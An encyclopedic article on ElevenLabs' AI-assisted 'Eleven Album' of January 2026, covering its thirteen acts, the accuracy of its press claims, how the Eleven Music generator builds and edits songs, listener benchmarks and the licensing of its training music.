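# The Eleven Album, ElevenLabs' release of AI-assisted music in January 2026

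## What ElevenLabs released and who took part

The audio company ElevenLabs released *The Eleven Album* on 21 January 2026. Thirteen acts, including the singers Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel, each made one track for it with Eleven Music, the company's model for generating songs, with or without vocals, from written instructions. *ElevenLabs made an AI album to plug its music generator* (Weatherbed, 2026) described the album as marketing for Eleven Music and for the Iconic Marketplace, ElevenLabs' platform where companies ask rights holders for permission to use an AI version of a famous voice.

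Piotr Dąbkowski and Mati Staniszewski, who grew up in Poland and disliked the poor dubbing of American films there, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Its first product was text to speech, software that reads writing aloud in a human-sounding voice. In January 2023 it launched tools for designing and cloning voices, and by June more than a million people had registered, according to *Investing in ElevenLabs* (Li, Kim and Moore, 2023). The company then added transcription, dubbing and sound effects, and did not release Eleven Music until August 2025. Music has stayed a small part of the business. Two weeks after the album came out, ElevenLabs (2026) announced a $500 million funding round at a valuation of $11 billion. Its plans for the money centred on voice agents that handle tasks such as customer support calls, and it mentioned music only in lists of what else its models do.

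A few terms are easy to confuse in discussions of the album. A prompt is the written instruction from which a model generates music, such as a line naming a genre, tempo and mood. An AI arrangement is instrumental backing generated by a model, over which a person may sing or speak. The Nashville songwriter Emily Falvey, for example, said she generated a tropical house track and wrote her song over it. A voice clone is a model's imitation of a particular person's voice, made from recordings of it. Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a 30-second clip was enough for ElevenLabs' software. A stem is one separated layer of a recording, such as the drums or vocals, that a producer can mix on its own. A song carries two separate copyrights, one in the composition (the music and words) and one in the sound recording (a particular recording of them).

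The acts did not all use the model in the same way, so the difference between an AI arrangement and a voice clone matters. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album*, summarising a Billboard report, described some tracks as entirely AI-generated, at times with AI soundalikes of famous people who had agreed to take part. On other tracks, it reported, human songwriters put their own ideas and voices over AI backing. ElevenLabs gives no such breakdown by track in its announcement, *Introducing The Eleven Album*, saying only that artists used the model "in different ways".

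By January 2026, AI-generated songs had reached the charts, and the big record labels had begun to license music to companies they had been suing. BitcoinEthereumNews' *ElevenLabs Just Dropped An AI Music Album Featuring Grammy Legends*, a reposted Forbes article, gives the example of "Walk My Walk" by the AI-generated artist Breaking Rust, which reached No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. That chart ranks only paid downloads in one genre, so No. 1 there means less than it sounds. NBC News' *Liza Minnelli is among the artists who collaborated* reports that Universal and Warner settled their copyright suits against the music generator Udio in late 2025 and signed licensing deals with AI music companies. Along with Sony, they had also licensed music to Klay, a small Los Angeles company. In September 2026, Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner,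 BMG* (2026) reported that Suno, another generator, would replace its older models with one trained on licensed Warner music and Suno's user data. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, described such licences as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. When the album came out, ElevenLabs had no deal with a major label, only with the publisher Kobalt and with Merlin, a licensing agency for independent labels. ElevenLabs (2026) announced its first agreement with a major label, Universal, on 10 September 2026.

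### The thirteen acts

The roster comes from the press release that ElevenLabs (2026) issued on the day the album came out. It includes performers in their late seventies and eighties, as well as artists who are not real people. Most of the descriptions below are based on the company's own, which are promotional.

| Act | Known for |
|---|---|
| Liza Minnelli | Singer and actor, Oscar winner for *Cabaret*; also holds an Emmy, a Grammy and a Tony |
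| Art Garfunkel | Half of the duo Simon & Garfunkel; eight Grammy Awards |
| Michael Feinstein | Singer and pianist who performs and preserves the Great American Songbook; five Grammy nominations |
| Patrick Patrikios | Songwriter and producer with credits for Britney Spears, Christina Aguilera and the Backstreet Boys |
| King Willonius | Comedian and musician who made the viral AI song "BBL Drizzy" |
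| IAMSU! | Rapper and producer from the San Francisco Bay Area; has worked with E-40 and Too $hort |
| Demitri Lerios | Film and television composer with music on Apple TV+, Netflix and HBO |
| Emily Falvey | Nashville singer and songwriter who also sings on electronic music |
| Sunsetto | Singer, songwriter and producer from Halifax, Nova Scotia; "your big break" and "BIG MACHINE" |
| KondZilla | Brazilian funk producer and music channel with about 40 billion YouTube views |
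| Chris Lyons | General partner at the investment firm a16z, also a producer and DJ |
| Kai | AI persona in the form of an anime DJ; "That's a Vibe" |
| Angelbaby | AI persona mixing grunge, post-punk and alt pop; over 400,000 monthly Spotify listeners |

Sources spell the surname of the composer Demitri Lerios in two ways. ElevenLabs wrote "Leiros" in its press release and its announcement, and BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Partners with ElevenLabs on New AI Music Project* (2026) repeated that spelling. ElevenLabs' album page, *Meet the Eleven Album*, and First Artists Management's *Demitri Lerios* both use "Lerios", which is presumably correct because First Artists Management is his agency.

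Kai and Angelbaby are AI personas, which are artist profiles presented as performers but not real people. In January ElevenLabs called each of them an "AI music artist", and its album page calls Kai a "virtual anime DJ" and Angelbaby a virtual artist "trapped in another dimension". ElevenLabs names no person behind either one. When the company, or a newspaper following it, speaks of thirteen artists who chose to work with AI, the count includes these two, although whoever runs their profiles made the choice.

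ElevenLabs described KondZilla in two different ways. In the press release, it called KondZilla a "Brazilian super-producer" and one of the most influential figures in funk and urban music, and included a first-person quotation about translating Brazilian funk into an English trap and R&B track. On the album page, the picture beside the KondZilla entry carries the name Tico, and the text describes a partner director at KondZilla who leads branded content, editorial projects and "AI-driven creativity". The track therefore seems to be by someone at the company, released under the company's famous name, though others at KondZilla may also have worked on it. ElevenLabs has not explained the difference.

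Lyons's firm, a16z (short for Andreessen Horowitz), owns part of ElevenLabs. Li and colleagues, investors at a16z, announced in June 2023 that the firm was co-leading ElevenLabs' Series A, an early funding round, and joining its board. The firm later invested more, and in February 2026, two weeks after the album, ElevenLabs wrote that a16z was "quadrupling down" in the new round. Neither announcement gives the size of the holding. Lyons also makes music, which ElevenLabs describes as a blend of hip-hop energy and "meditative frequencies". The press release includes his job title but doesn't mention that his employer is a shareholder, which a reader weighing an artist's endorsement of the product would want to know.

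Minnelli had also dealt with the company before, as a licensor. In 2024, eighteen months before the album, ElevenLabs licensed the voices of four dead actors for its reading app. One of them was her mother, Judy Garland, and Minnelli spoke for the Garland estate. Domus' *New AI raises the voices of famous dead actors from the dead* (2024) quotes her praising the "spectacular new technology".

### How the tracks came out

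"Album" is a loose term for these thirteen songs, since an album is normally a single release with a fixed set of tracks in a fixed order. According to ElevenLabs, the artists released their tracks through their own streaming channels so that the streaming revenue would go to them. Each song had its own cover image, and the thirteen were brought together on a page of ElevenLabs' site and in a public Spotify playlist. eWeek's *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (2026) called the release a "compilation", which is closer, and ElevenLabs' press release used both "album" and "music series".

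The playlist was also incomplete at first. Mashable's *An AI Liza Minnelli is the star of the ‘Eleven Album’* (2026) reported that many of the songs were on it, but not Minnelli's "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This". Listeners could hear that track on ElevenLabs' website, and a spokesperson told Mashable that all the songs would be on Spotify soon. The staggered release might explain why early reports disagree about the number of tracks. McQuarrie (2026), in *Renowned Artists Collaborated on The Eleven Album by ElevenLabs*, counted eight on 22 January. The Daily Beast's *Music Legend, 79, Ends 13-Year Hiatus With AI Song* reported eleven songs by eleven musicians, a count that may leave out the two AI personas or may come from the album's title. The company's own account implies thirteen tracks, one from each of thirteen contributors.

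Reports also conflict on where people could listen. Consequence wrote that ElevenLabs had signed an exclusive partnership with Spotify and that the album would be available only there. *The Eleven Album* (2026), posted on Art Garfunkel's official website on the day of release, says it was on "major streaming platforms". The album can't have been strictly exclusive to Spotify, since ElevenLabs' own press release also sent listeners to the company's website, and it doesn't mention exclusivity. Garfunkel's site isn't fully reliable either, since the same post describes the whole collection as "created entirely through artificial intelligence", which Minnelli flatly denies about her own voice. Both accounts could be partly right if the playlist existed only on Spotify but individual artists were free to put their tracks wherever they liked. That would be consistent with release through the artists'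 own channels, but ElevenLabs has not published the terms of any arrangement with Spotify.

By June 2026 the album page listed twenty acts, up from thirteen. The seven newcomers were Lei Swan, Stefano, Poison Ivory, Danger Twins, Kes, Justin Love and Skye Louise, and the page did not distinguish them from the original thirteen. According to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*, the same seven acts make up *Eleven Album Vol. 2*, an eight-track set released around the end of April with the official launch of ElevenMusic, the company's streaming and remixing service. The producer Roahn "Firstborn" Hylton oversaw the set, which favours songwriters and producers who had worked behind the scenes. ElevenMusic users can remix the tracks. With the second volume, the January album became Volume 1, and the page no longer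 shows which acts were on it.

### The claims in the press release

ElevenLabs' boldest claim was that the album was a first, though its wording varied. In the body of the press release, the company called it the first large-scale collaboration between multiple music artists and AI to use a "creator-first, rights-secure framework". Staniszewski, the chief executive, left out the framework in his quotation and called it the first large-scale artist-AI collaboration to unite talent with so many streams and awards. NBC News attributed a third version to the company, that this was the first major AI-generated album made with full permission from human artists. BroadwayWorld and Forbes also repeated the claim as ElevenLabs' own words, without checking it against earlier projects.

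Staniszewski's broad version of the claim is hard to sustain. In January 2018 the French project SKYGGE released *Hello World*, an album that several musicians, including Stromae and Kiesza, made with AI composition software. The software helped compose songs rather than generating finished recordings from a prompt, and it is debatable whether the project was "large-scale", but *The Eleven Album*, with thirteen tracks, is not especially large either. The narrower version is safer mostly because its terms are vague. ElevenLabs does not define "creator-first" or "rights-secure" in the press release, and an earlier project would have to match both to count against the claim. Whether the terms are accurate depends on what music the model was trained on and what the artists own.

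The audience figures are more doubtful. The press release puts the participating artists' combined total at "over 5 billion streams", but Staniszewski's quotation further down puts it at "over 1 billion". Both can be true, but a company would hardly choose the lower figure if it trusted the higher. The announcement page gives only "billions of streams", and on the later album page ElevenLabs credits more than 5 billion streams to Patrikios alone.

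If that last figure is right, one producer's catalogue would account for the entire collective total, so the total can't be used to judge the audiences of the other twelve acts. Patrikios writes and produces for other performers, so those streams are probably largely plays of records released under their names. ElevenLabs doesn't state how it counted, which services it included, or whether it credits a songwriter with all of a song's streams. Both totals evidently exclude KondZilla's roughly 40 billion YouTube views, which far exceed either one. Any of these figures could be accurate under some method of counting, but none measures how many people listened to *The Eleven Album*.

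Garfunkel's eight Grammys alone support the claim of "multiple Grammy Awards". The press release's description of Eleven Music as "newly unveiled" is more doubtful, because ElevenLabs had opened the generator to the public in August 2025, more than five months before the album. The description would be fair if the generator had launched in December 2025, as Mashable reported.

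## How Eleven Music generates and edits a song

The thirteen acts probably all used the first version of Eleven Music, which ElevenLabs has since replaced twice. ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music is Here* announced that version in August 2025. A reposted TechCrunch article, *ElevenLabs’s new music generation model can switch genres mid-track* (2026), supports that date by placing the first version nearly ten months before Music v2. The website AI Musicpreneur dates the launch of v2 to 26 May 2026, four months after the album. ElevenLabs could have given the artists access to an unreleased version, but it has not said so, and its album announcement doesn't name the version they used.

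Mashable's date of December 2025 is therefore wrong for the launch. Some time after August, when users had made more than 8 million songs, ElevenLabs released new editing tools, described in its *Eleven Music*. One of them split songs into stems. The album announcement lists six-stem downloads, so the tools had presumably come out by 21 January. If they came out in December, Mashable may have mistaken their release for the launch of the generator.

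| Version | Released | Main changes, according to ElevenLabs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music v1 | August 2025 | First public version | Removal due on 31 January 2027 |
| Music v2 | May 2026 | Changes of genre within a song, fast rap, embedded sound effects, better editing of single sections | Still available |
| Music v2.5 | September 2026 | Richer melodies, more natural instruments, closer match to the prompt | Newest version |

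Eleven Music is the model, and ElevenMusic, written as one word, is the streaming and remixing app. ElevenCreative is a separate product for businesses and professional creators. White (2026) writes for ElevenLabs in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* that both products use the same underlying technology. Mulliner (2026) announced v2.5 as the app's new default in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*.

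### From a prompt to a plan

ElevenLabs' *Music quickstart*, a guide for developers, gives an example prompt for an intense electronic track for a video game scene, with "driving synth arpeggios, punchy drums, distorted bass", a tempo of 130 to 150 beats per minute and rising tension. The developer sends the prompt to ElevenLabs through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and sets the track's length to ten seconds.

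ElevenLabs' software turns the prompt into a composition plan, which is a structured list of the track's sections with a length, a set of musical descriptions and any lyrics for each. It makes such a plan for every prompt, whether or not the user asks to see it. A user can also request the plan alone, change it, and submit it in place of the prompt. For the video game track, the plan looks roughly like this:

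| Part | Length | Styles to include | Styles to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole track | 10 seconds | Electronic, fast-paced, synth arpeggios, punchy drums, distorted bass, glitch effects | Acoustic, slow, minimalist, ambient, lo-fi |
| Intro | 3 seconds | Rising arpeggio, noise sweep, soft kick drum building tension | Soft pads, melodic vocals, ambient textures |
| Peak Drop | 4 seconds | Full drums, bass stab, rapid arpeggios | Smooth transitions, clean bass, slow buildup |
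| Final Burst | 3 seconds | Glitch stutter, chopped voice sample, snare rolls | Long reverb, fade-out, gentle melodies |

The plan adds a chopped voice sample and a list of styles to avoid, neither of which was in the prompt. It also replaces the prompt's tempo range, "130–150 bpm", with "fast-paced". A musician who needed exactly 140 beats per minute would do better to write that into the plan.

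The plan also doesn't specify a melody or chord sequence. Its fields cover styles, lengths and words, and the model creates the tune when it generates the audio. A user who dislikes only the melody of a chorus can change the description or try again, but can't change individual notes through the plan.

The lyric fields are empty in the video game example because the track is instrumental. ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* includes a sample plan for a pop song with lyrics, written for the first version of the model. The song has two verses, a pre-chorus, a chorus and an outro, and lasts 64 seconds at 120 beats per minute, with four beats to the bar. Each bar lasts two seconds, so each 16-second verse is eight bars long. Every section can hold up to 30 lines of lyrics. Instructions such as "whispered" belong among the styles, presumably because the model might otherwise sing them.

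Users who don't want to write a plan can put much of this in the prompt. They can supply their own lyrics or let the model write them. ElevenLabs' *Prompting Eleven Music* also suggests timing cues, such as asking for lyrics to start at 15 seconds or for only instrumental music after 1:45.

As of June 2026, ElevenLabs' *Music quickstart* warned that a prompt that names a band or musician, or includes copyrighted lyrics, returns an error and a suggested rewording. In its example, the prompt asks for a song that sounds like "Bohemian Rhapsody", and the suggested rewording describes an epic rock ballad with operatic harmonies without naming the song. If the same rule applied in January 2026, nobody could have used the public version to make a soundalike of a star on the album just by typing the star's name.

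Music v2 introduced a new plan format. The current version of ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* describes a song as a sequence of up to 30 chunks, with the styles in the opening chunk setting the genre for the whole song. Users can put short cues, such as one for a guitar solo, between the lyrics and choose how closely each chunk follows its neighbours. Nishimura (2026), a developer, used the format in June to make a short J-pop demo and a 45-second orchestral piece.

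### Editing, stems and export

The November 2025 version of ElevenLabs' *Music*, the guide closest in date to the album, describes the website rather than the API. A user typed a prompt and chose the number of variants and a length between ten seconds and five minutes. For complex songs, ElevenLabs recommended starting with about 30 seconds and adding sections one at a time. Trying again was cheap, at least with the later v2. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* gives its API price as $0.15 per minute, or 45 cents for a three-minute attempt.

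The generated song then appeared in an editor, divided into sections. The user could rewrite the lyrics, add or delete sections, drag a section's edge to change its length, or list styles to include and exclude. The user could also type an instruction such as "Make the chorus more energetic". In the video game track, for example, a composer could stretch the Peak Drop from four seconds to eight and exclude voices from the Final Burst. The audio stayed the same until the composer pressed Generate, when the model made a new version of the song with all the changes.

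Regenerating a whole song is a problem for anyone who wants to keep most of it, such as a singer who has already recorded a vocal over the backing. The tools released after the launch let users regenerate one section without re-rendering the full track, a technique known as inpainting. Developers could also use it to change a phrase of the lyrics, extend or shorten a passage, or make a loop. ElevenLabs says in *Introducing Music v2* that v2 does this better and can rework a bridge without changing the chorus.

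With v1 plans, the model keeps strictly to the section lengths by default. ElevenLabs says that relaxing this setting improves audio quality and makes transitions more natural. A songwriter could let the lengths vary, but a composer scoring a film scene to the second would need the strict setting and have to accept somewhat worse sound.

The user can download a finished song whole or as stems. The two-stem option separates the vocals from everything else, the four-stem option separates vocals, drums, bass and the remainder, and the six-stem option divides the song further. At launch, ElevenLabs charged half the cost of generating the song for two stems and the full cost for four. It calls the feature "stem separation", which suggests that software extracts the stems from a finished mix rather than generating each one alone. This kind of separation usually leaves faint traces of one instrument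 in another's stem, though ElevenLabs publishes no measurements of how clean its stems are.

Mixing happens outside Eleven Music. A producer loads the stems into a digital audio workstation, the standard software for recording and mixing, and can then turn down the drums, replace the bass or add live instruments. The producer can also discard the generated vocal and record a human vocalist over the AI-generated instrumental stem. The foreground of the finished song can then sound entirely human, so listeners can't reliably tell by ear which parts a model made.

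The file format may also have limited the artists. In November 2025, the website exported only MP3 files, at 44.1 kHz and 128 to 192 kilobits per second, so the artists mixed from MP3s unless ElevenLabs gave them better files than its customers got. Uncompressed stereo at CD quality takes about 1,411 kilobits per second, so the MP3s held between an eleventh and a seventh as much data. ElevenLabs claimed that all exports kept the "full dynamic range and frequency response" of the original. That is doubtful at the lower rate, because MP3 encoders normally cut the highest frequencies there. By December 2026, ElevenLabs also offered WAV, an uncompressed format, and Mulliner announced lossless downloads in the ElevenMusic app with v2.5.

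### How a model turns text into sound

ElevenLabs discloses almost nothing about how Eleven Music turns a plan into audio. The overview page of its documentation, *Eleven Music*, calls the product a "Text to Music model", and the album page calls it an "AI engine" with "deep musical intelligence". The company's launch posts and user documentation don't give the model's architecture or size. Research papers explain how generators of this kind usually work, but Eleven Music may differ in any of the details.

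The main difficulty is the amount of data. Digital audio records the height of a sound wave at regular intervals, and at 44.1 kHz it stores 44,100 samples per second for each channel. Three minutes of stereo therefore contains 44,100 × 2 × 180 = 15,876,000 samples. A model that produced them one by one would need nearly 16 million steps. To repeat a chorus from a minute earlier, it would have to use samples from more than 5 million steps back.

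Developers avoid this problem by compressing the audio first. They train two neural networks together, an encoder that reduces a recording to a much shorter code and a decoder that rebuilds the sound from it. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt recording sounds close to the original. In many systems the code consists of whole numbers called tokens, each of which identifies an entry in a learned table of sound patterns. Suppose the encoder produces 50 sets of four tokens per second. Three minutes of music then takes 36,000 tokens instead of 15,876,000 sample values, and the chorus from a minute ago is only 12,000 tokens back.

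Developers train a separate model to produce this code from text, using recordings paired with descriptions and often lyrics. It learns which codes tend to go with phrases such as "brushed snare" or "1950s crooner". *Shao* (2026) presents a model that treats music as a sequence of such tokens and predicts each one from the text and the tokens before it, much as a chatbot predicts words. Diffusion models instead start with random noise in place of the code and remove it in repeated steps, guided by the text, until a usable code remains. In either case, the decoder then turns the code into sound. Both methods normally involve chance, so the same prompt can produce quite different songs.

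The decoder can't recover detail that the encoder discarded during compression, so it can only replace it with something plausible. This limits how good a song can sound, whatever the prompt.

Some recent systems also plan the music before they generate audio. *YuE2* (2026) first writes the melody and chords as symbols, and *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) separates musical planning from sound rendering. Eleven Music's composition plan serves a similar purpose but is much coarser. It sets the order, length and character of the sections and leaves melody and harmony to the audio stage. ElevenLabs doesn't say what writes the plan, but it is probably a language model, since both the prompt and the plan are text.

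### How it compares with other generators

Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, includes Eleven Music in its listening tests. *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* gives the results, and *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology* explains the design. Each evaluator hears two tracks that different models made from the same prompt, with the models' names hidden, and picks the better one. The tracks run for about three minutes where the model allows it, and the models write their own lyrics. Artificial Analysis adjusts the loudness so that a louder track has no advantage, and it counts only votes from evaluators it has vetted.

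The company converts the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means listeners prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The scores for instrumentals come from Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, which in September 2026 still used votes from the public. The two columns below have different reference points, so scores can't be compared between them.

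| Model | Songs with vocals, November 2026 | Instrumentals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven Music v1 | 999 ± 18 | 1002 ± 22 |
| Eleven Music v2 | 1002 ± 18 | 1050 ± 14 |
| Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 ± 18 | Not listed |
| Highest-rated model | Suno v6, 1144 ± 18 | Mureka V9, 1177 ± 17 |

The version that the artists probably used came tenth of thirteen models for songs with vocals and fourteenth of sixteen for instrumentals. Its score suggests that listeners would choose Suno v6 over it about 70% of the time. Suno V5 is a fairer comparison, because it was available before the album came out and Suno v6 is much newer. Suno V5 scored 1137 for instrumentals, a lead that suggests listeners would prefer it about 69% of the time. Other generators were therefore making music that people liked better, though Eleven Music's output may still be "studio-grade", as ElevenLabs calls it.

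The scores also only partly support ElevenLabs' claims of progress. For instrumentals, v2 is clearly ahead of v1. Mulliner calls v2.5 "a meaningful step up in quality", but for songs with vocals it leads v1 by only 17 points, which corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons, and the margins of error overlap.

These tests don't measure the album itself, because they use the first track each model produces, with no selection, editing or human singing. An artist can generate twenty versions and keep eight bars of one. Evaluators can also vote after hearing only ten seconds of each track, so the scores probably reflect sound and style more than whether a song stays coherent to the end.

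Other comparisons are scarce because developers of rival models tend to leave ElevenLabs out. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a blind test with 50 people who had experience making music, but the competing systems came only from Suno, Mureka and MiniMax. Listeners in *Shao* compared eight systems, and *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* covers four commercial rivals, but neither includes Eleven Music.

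ElevenLabs acknowledges in its documentation that outputs from the standard model "may vary significantly in instrumentation, texture, production style, and feel", which makes it hard for a musician to get a consistent sound from prompts alone. To address this, it offers a paid feature that adapts the model to tracks the user uploads and owns. With v2 and v2.5, users can also upload about 30 seconds of audio as a guide to style, but ElevenLabs warns that asking for a rap track based on a jazz recording may not work well. The maximum length of a song is unclear. In December 2026, the overview page listed it as five minutes, while the user guide, ElevenLabs' *Music*, listed it as ten.

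## What music the model was trained on

ElevenLabs' ethical case for the album rests on a claim about what its music model was trained on. When the album came out, Sophia Noel, who works in the company's partnerships team, told NBC News that the model is "fully trained on licensed music" and that ElevenLabs "didn't steal or take any music" to create it. ElevenLabs hasn't published the evidence for this, though it may well be true. The artists probably used the first version of Eleven Music, but the company's best-known licences, with the publisher Kobalt and the licensing agency Merlin, were for a later model.

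### What a training licence permits

A developer trains a music model by copying many recordings and running training software on them. A training licence gives permission to do this, and typically sets out which works the developer may use, for what purpose and for how long, and what the owners receive. AI developers have argued in court that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, lets them train without a licence.

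Permission has to cover both copyrights in a song. The songwriter, or a publisher acting for the songwriter, controls the composition, while a record label usually controls the sound recording. A developer that has only the label's permission could still infringe the songwriter's copyright. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sells AI companies a dataset called PLAI that bundles both sets of rights with the sound files.

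A fully licensed dataset can include performances by musicians who were never asked for permission. A singer who signed over a recording to a label may have no say in whether the label licenses it, depending on the contract. Session players usually own the copyright to neither the recording nor the song.

### The Kobalt and Merlin deals

ElevenLabs announced its deals with Kobalt and Merlin on 5 August 2025, the day it launched Eleven Music. Kobalt represents songwriters, and Merlin negotiates licences for about 30,000 independent labels and distributors, according to Billboard. None of the three companies has published a contract. Most of the known terms come from unnamed sources and from messages Kobalt sent to its clients, which reporters obtained.

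| | Kobalt | Merlin |
|---|---|---|
| Rights licensed | Compositions | Sound recordings |
| Who opts in | Songwriters and other clients | Member labels and distributors |
| Term | Two years, worldwide | Undisclosed |
| Payment | Share of a royalty pool, based on the number and popularity of works used | Similar, according to an unnamed source |
| Safeguards | No identifiable soundalikes, watermarking, outside screening of outputs | Similar, according to the same source |
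| Still undisclosed | Size of the pool, popularity weights, works included | Exact payment terms, works included |

Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’* reported that an opted-in song could be included only if Kobalt controlled all of the mechanical rights, meaning the rights to reproduce the composition, and Merlin cleared the matching recording. A song by two writers would be excluded if another publisher represented one of them, as would a song written entirely by a Kobalt client but recorded for Universal. These conditions rule out a lot of current pop, which often has several writers with different publishers.

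The famous names in the coverage are a poor guide to what music the deals supplied. Dataconomy's *ElevenLabs launches AI music tool with commercial rights* (2025) mentioned Adele and Nirvana among the artists Merlin represents, and Beck and Bon Iver among Kobalt's. Artists on these rosters had not necessarily opted in, and the companies have not published a list of participants.

Compositions and recordings each get about half of the royalties, while on streaming services compositions get about a quarter and recordings the rest, according to Music Business Worldwide. Kobalt secured a "most favoured nation" clause, which automatically improves its terms if a label negotiates better ones.

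The participants then share a pool according to how many of their works ElevenLabs used in training, weighted by how popular those works are on other platforms. Suppose the pool for compositions held $100,000 and the training set contained 10,000 songs. A songwriter with 20 songs of average popularity would get $200, and one whose 20 songs were twice as popular would get about $400. The real sums could be very different, since the size of the pool is undisclosed and Billboard's source wouldn't say which popularity figures Kobalt uses.

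This formula pays for a song's inclusion in the dataset, so a song that strongly shapes the model's output earns no more than an equally popular song that hardly affects it. *Sweden’s STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* describes a different approach, in which a Swedish royalty-collecting society paired its training licence with software that calculates how much each training example influenced an output. If the calculation is reliable, payments could be based on that influence.

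If the two-year term began with the announcement, it will end in August 2027. A song's influence is hard to remove from a trained model, and the reported terms don't cover whether ElevenLabs would then have to retrain or withdraw the model.

Most of the safeguards apply to the model's outputs. Kobalt told its clients that these would contain no song titles, no names of artists, songwriters or companies, and no lyrics. It presumably meant existing lyrics, since Eleven Music writes and sings new ones. Kobalt also said that an outside company, which it did not name, would detect and block copyrighted material. Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals* noted that ElevenLabs' terms at launch already banned prompts that name musicians, songs, albums, publishers or labels.

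ElevenLabs promises its customers less than Kobalt promised its songwriters. Kobalt listed "watermarking and fingerprinting to monitor usage" among the protections. In its *Music Terms* (2026), last updated in October, ElevenLabs says it may mark outputs as AI-generated but doesn't guarantee a watermark on any of them. It also makes users responsible for checking that an output is clear to publish.

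### What went into the first model

In the press release launching Eleven Music, ElevenLabs said that it had developed the first model with "a range of partners", whom it did not name. Kobalt and Merlin's artists and songwriters would help to develop a later model, Eleven Music Pro, which it planned to release in the coming months. Some coverage instead treated the Kobalt and Merlin deals as the legal basis for the model released that day. ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Debuts Eleven Music with Kobalt, Merlin Backing*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that the deals gave the model's music "legal cover for broad commercial use".

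ElevenLabs seems never to have released a model under that name. Its documentation lists only v1, v2 and v2.5. The company could have added Kobalt and Merlin songs to v1 before the artists used it, since the *Eleven Music v1 Terms* (2025) cover any updates within the v1 family, such as a v1.5. It has not said whether it did. The Kobalt and Merlin deals are therefore weak evidence of what music the album's model was trained on.

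There is better evidence about production music, which composers write for films, advertisements and other media. Music Business Worldwide understood that ElevenLabs had trained its basic tier on this music. A likely supplier is SourceAudio, a platform that licenses music for such uses. On 22 July 2025, SourceAudio (2025) announced that it would be ElevenLabs' preferred music licensing partner. ElevenLabs would get access to millions of songs for training, from a network of more than 4,000 catalogues that includes production music libraries and independent labels.

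SourceAudio's consent process looks fairly strong. In a press release that June, the company said that it showed rights holders the price, structure and intended use of each deal before they opted in. Drew Silverstein, its president of AI strategy, told Music AI that they are "always opted out by default". The release put SourceAudio's whole training catalogue at more than 14 million tracks, but because rights holders must opt in, that figure is an upper limit on what ElevenLabs could get from the company. Digital Music News' *ElevenLabs Comes Out Swinging With an AI Music Generator* also cautioned that it was unclear whether every track was usable.

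SourceAudio was probably not the only supplier of the training music. It announced the partnership only two weeks before Eleven Music launched, and training a model and preparing it for release normally takes longer. Either ElevenLabs had the music well before the announcement or it relied on other suppliers. Billboard mentioned an earlier deal with Landr, a music production and distribution platform. It also quoted Mati Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' chief executive, as saying there were "a number of other partners" that the press release did not mention.

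Staniszewski also described the data more loosely than Noel did. At the launch he said that ElevenLabs was "strictly using data we have access to", according to Data Phoenix's *ElevenLabs launches an AI music generator that creates full songs*. Access to a recording isn't the same as a licence to train on it, although he may have chosen his words carelessly. In May 2024, the technology site VentureBeat asked whether the training data for an earlier ElevenLabs music model included copyrighted material, and the company declined to comment, according to sixpeas's *ElevenLabs and ethics of genAI for music*. It is unknown whether v1 draws on that model at all.

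No outsider appears to have checked the training data. The company that Kobalt described screens outputs, which can't establish what the model was trained on, because a model can learn from a song without reproducing a recognisable piece of it. An auditor would need a list of the recordings and the licence for each one. ElevenLabs names no datasets in its documentation and says only that it created Eleven Music "in collaboration with labels, publishers, and artists".

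The same gap remains for later versions. The Decoder reported that ElevenLabs said it had trained v2 only on licensed data, partly through Believe, a music distribution company, but the source of the rest is unexplained. Believe confirmed its licence on 30 April 2026, three months after the album's release, Music Business Worldwide reported.

Noel's claim is still plausible. SourceAudio alone could have legally supplied a very large dataset, and the well-known lawsuits against ElevenLabs concern voices rather than music. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s* describes a suit by two voice actors, which the company settled, and a class action by journalists and voice workers that was still ongoing in September 2026. But the absence of music lawsuits is only modest evidence for the claim, because a composer can't easily discover whether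 a model was trained on a particular track.

### Justine Bateman's objection

Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and author who opposes generative AI in the arts, told Mashable for its report on the album that "99.9 percent of the time" AI is made "wholly out of completely stolen work". She was talking about AI in general, and her figure is rhetorical.

Her claim, taken literally, allows for exceptions, and Eleven Music may be one. The charge would apply only if ElevenLabs had trained mainly on unlicensed recordings while buying access to millions of licensed ones, and then misled the public. That's possible, but no public evidence suggests it. The licences do have a limit, since Noel spoke only about music and Eleven Music can also write lyrics. It probably does so with the help of a language model, and developers have commonly trained language models on text without asking its authors. ElevenLabs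 has not said where its lyric-writing ability comes from.

Bateman also compared AI art to mashing together three great chefs' meals and moulding the result into the shape of a chicken breast, and asked whether the person who did it had cooked. Her objection applies even to a model trained on licensed music, because the question would be the same if the chefs had sold their meals willingly. Whether the objection applies to the album depends on how much of each track a person wrote, sang or arranged, which varied from act to act.

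### Competition with working musicians

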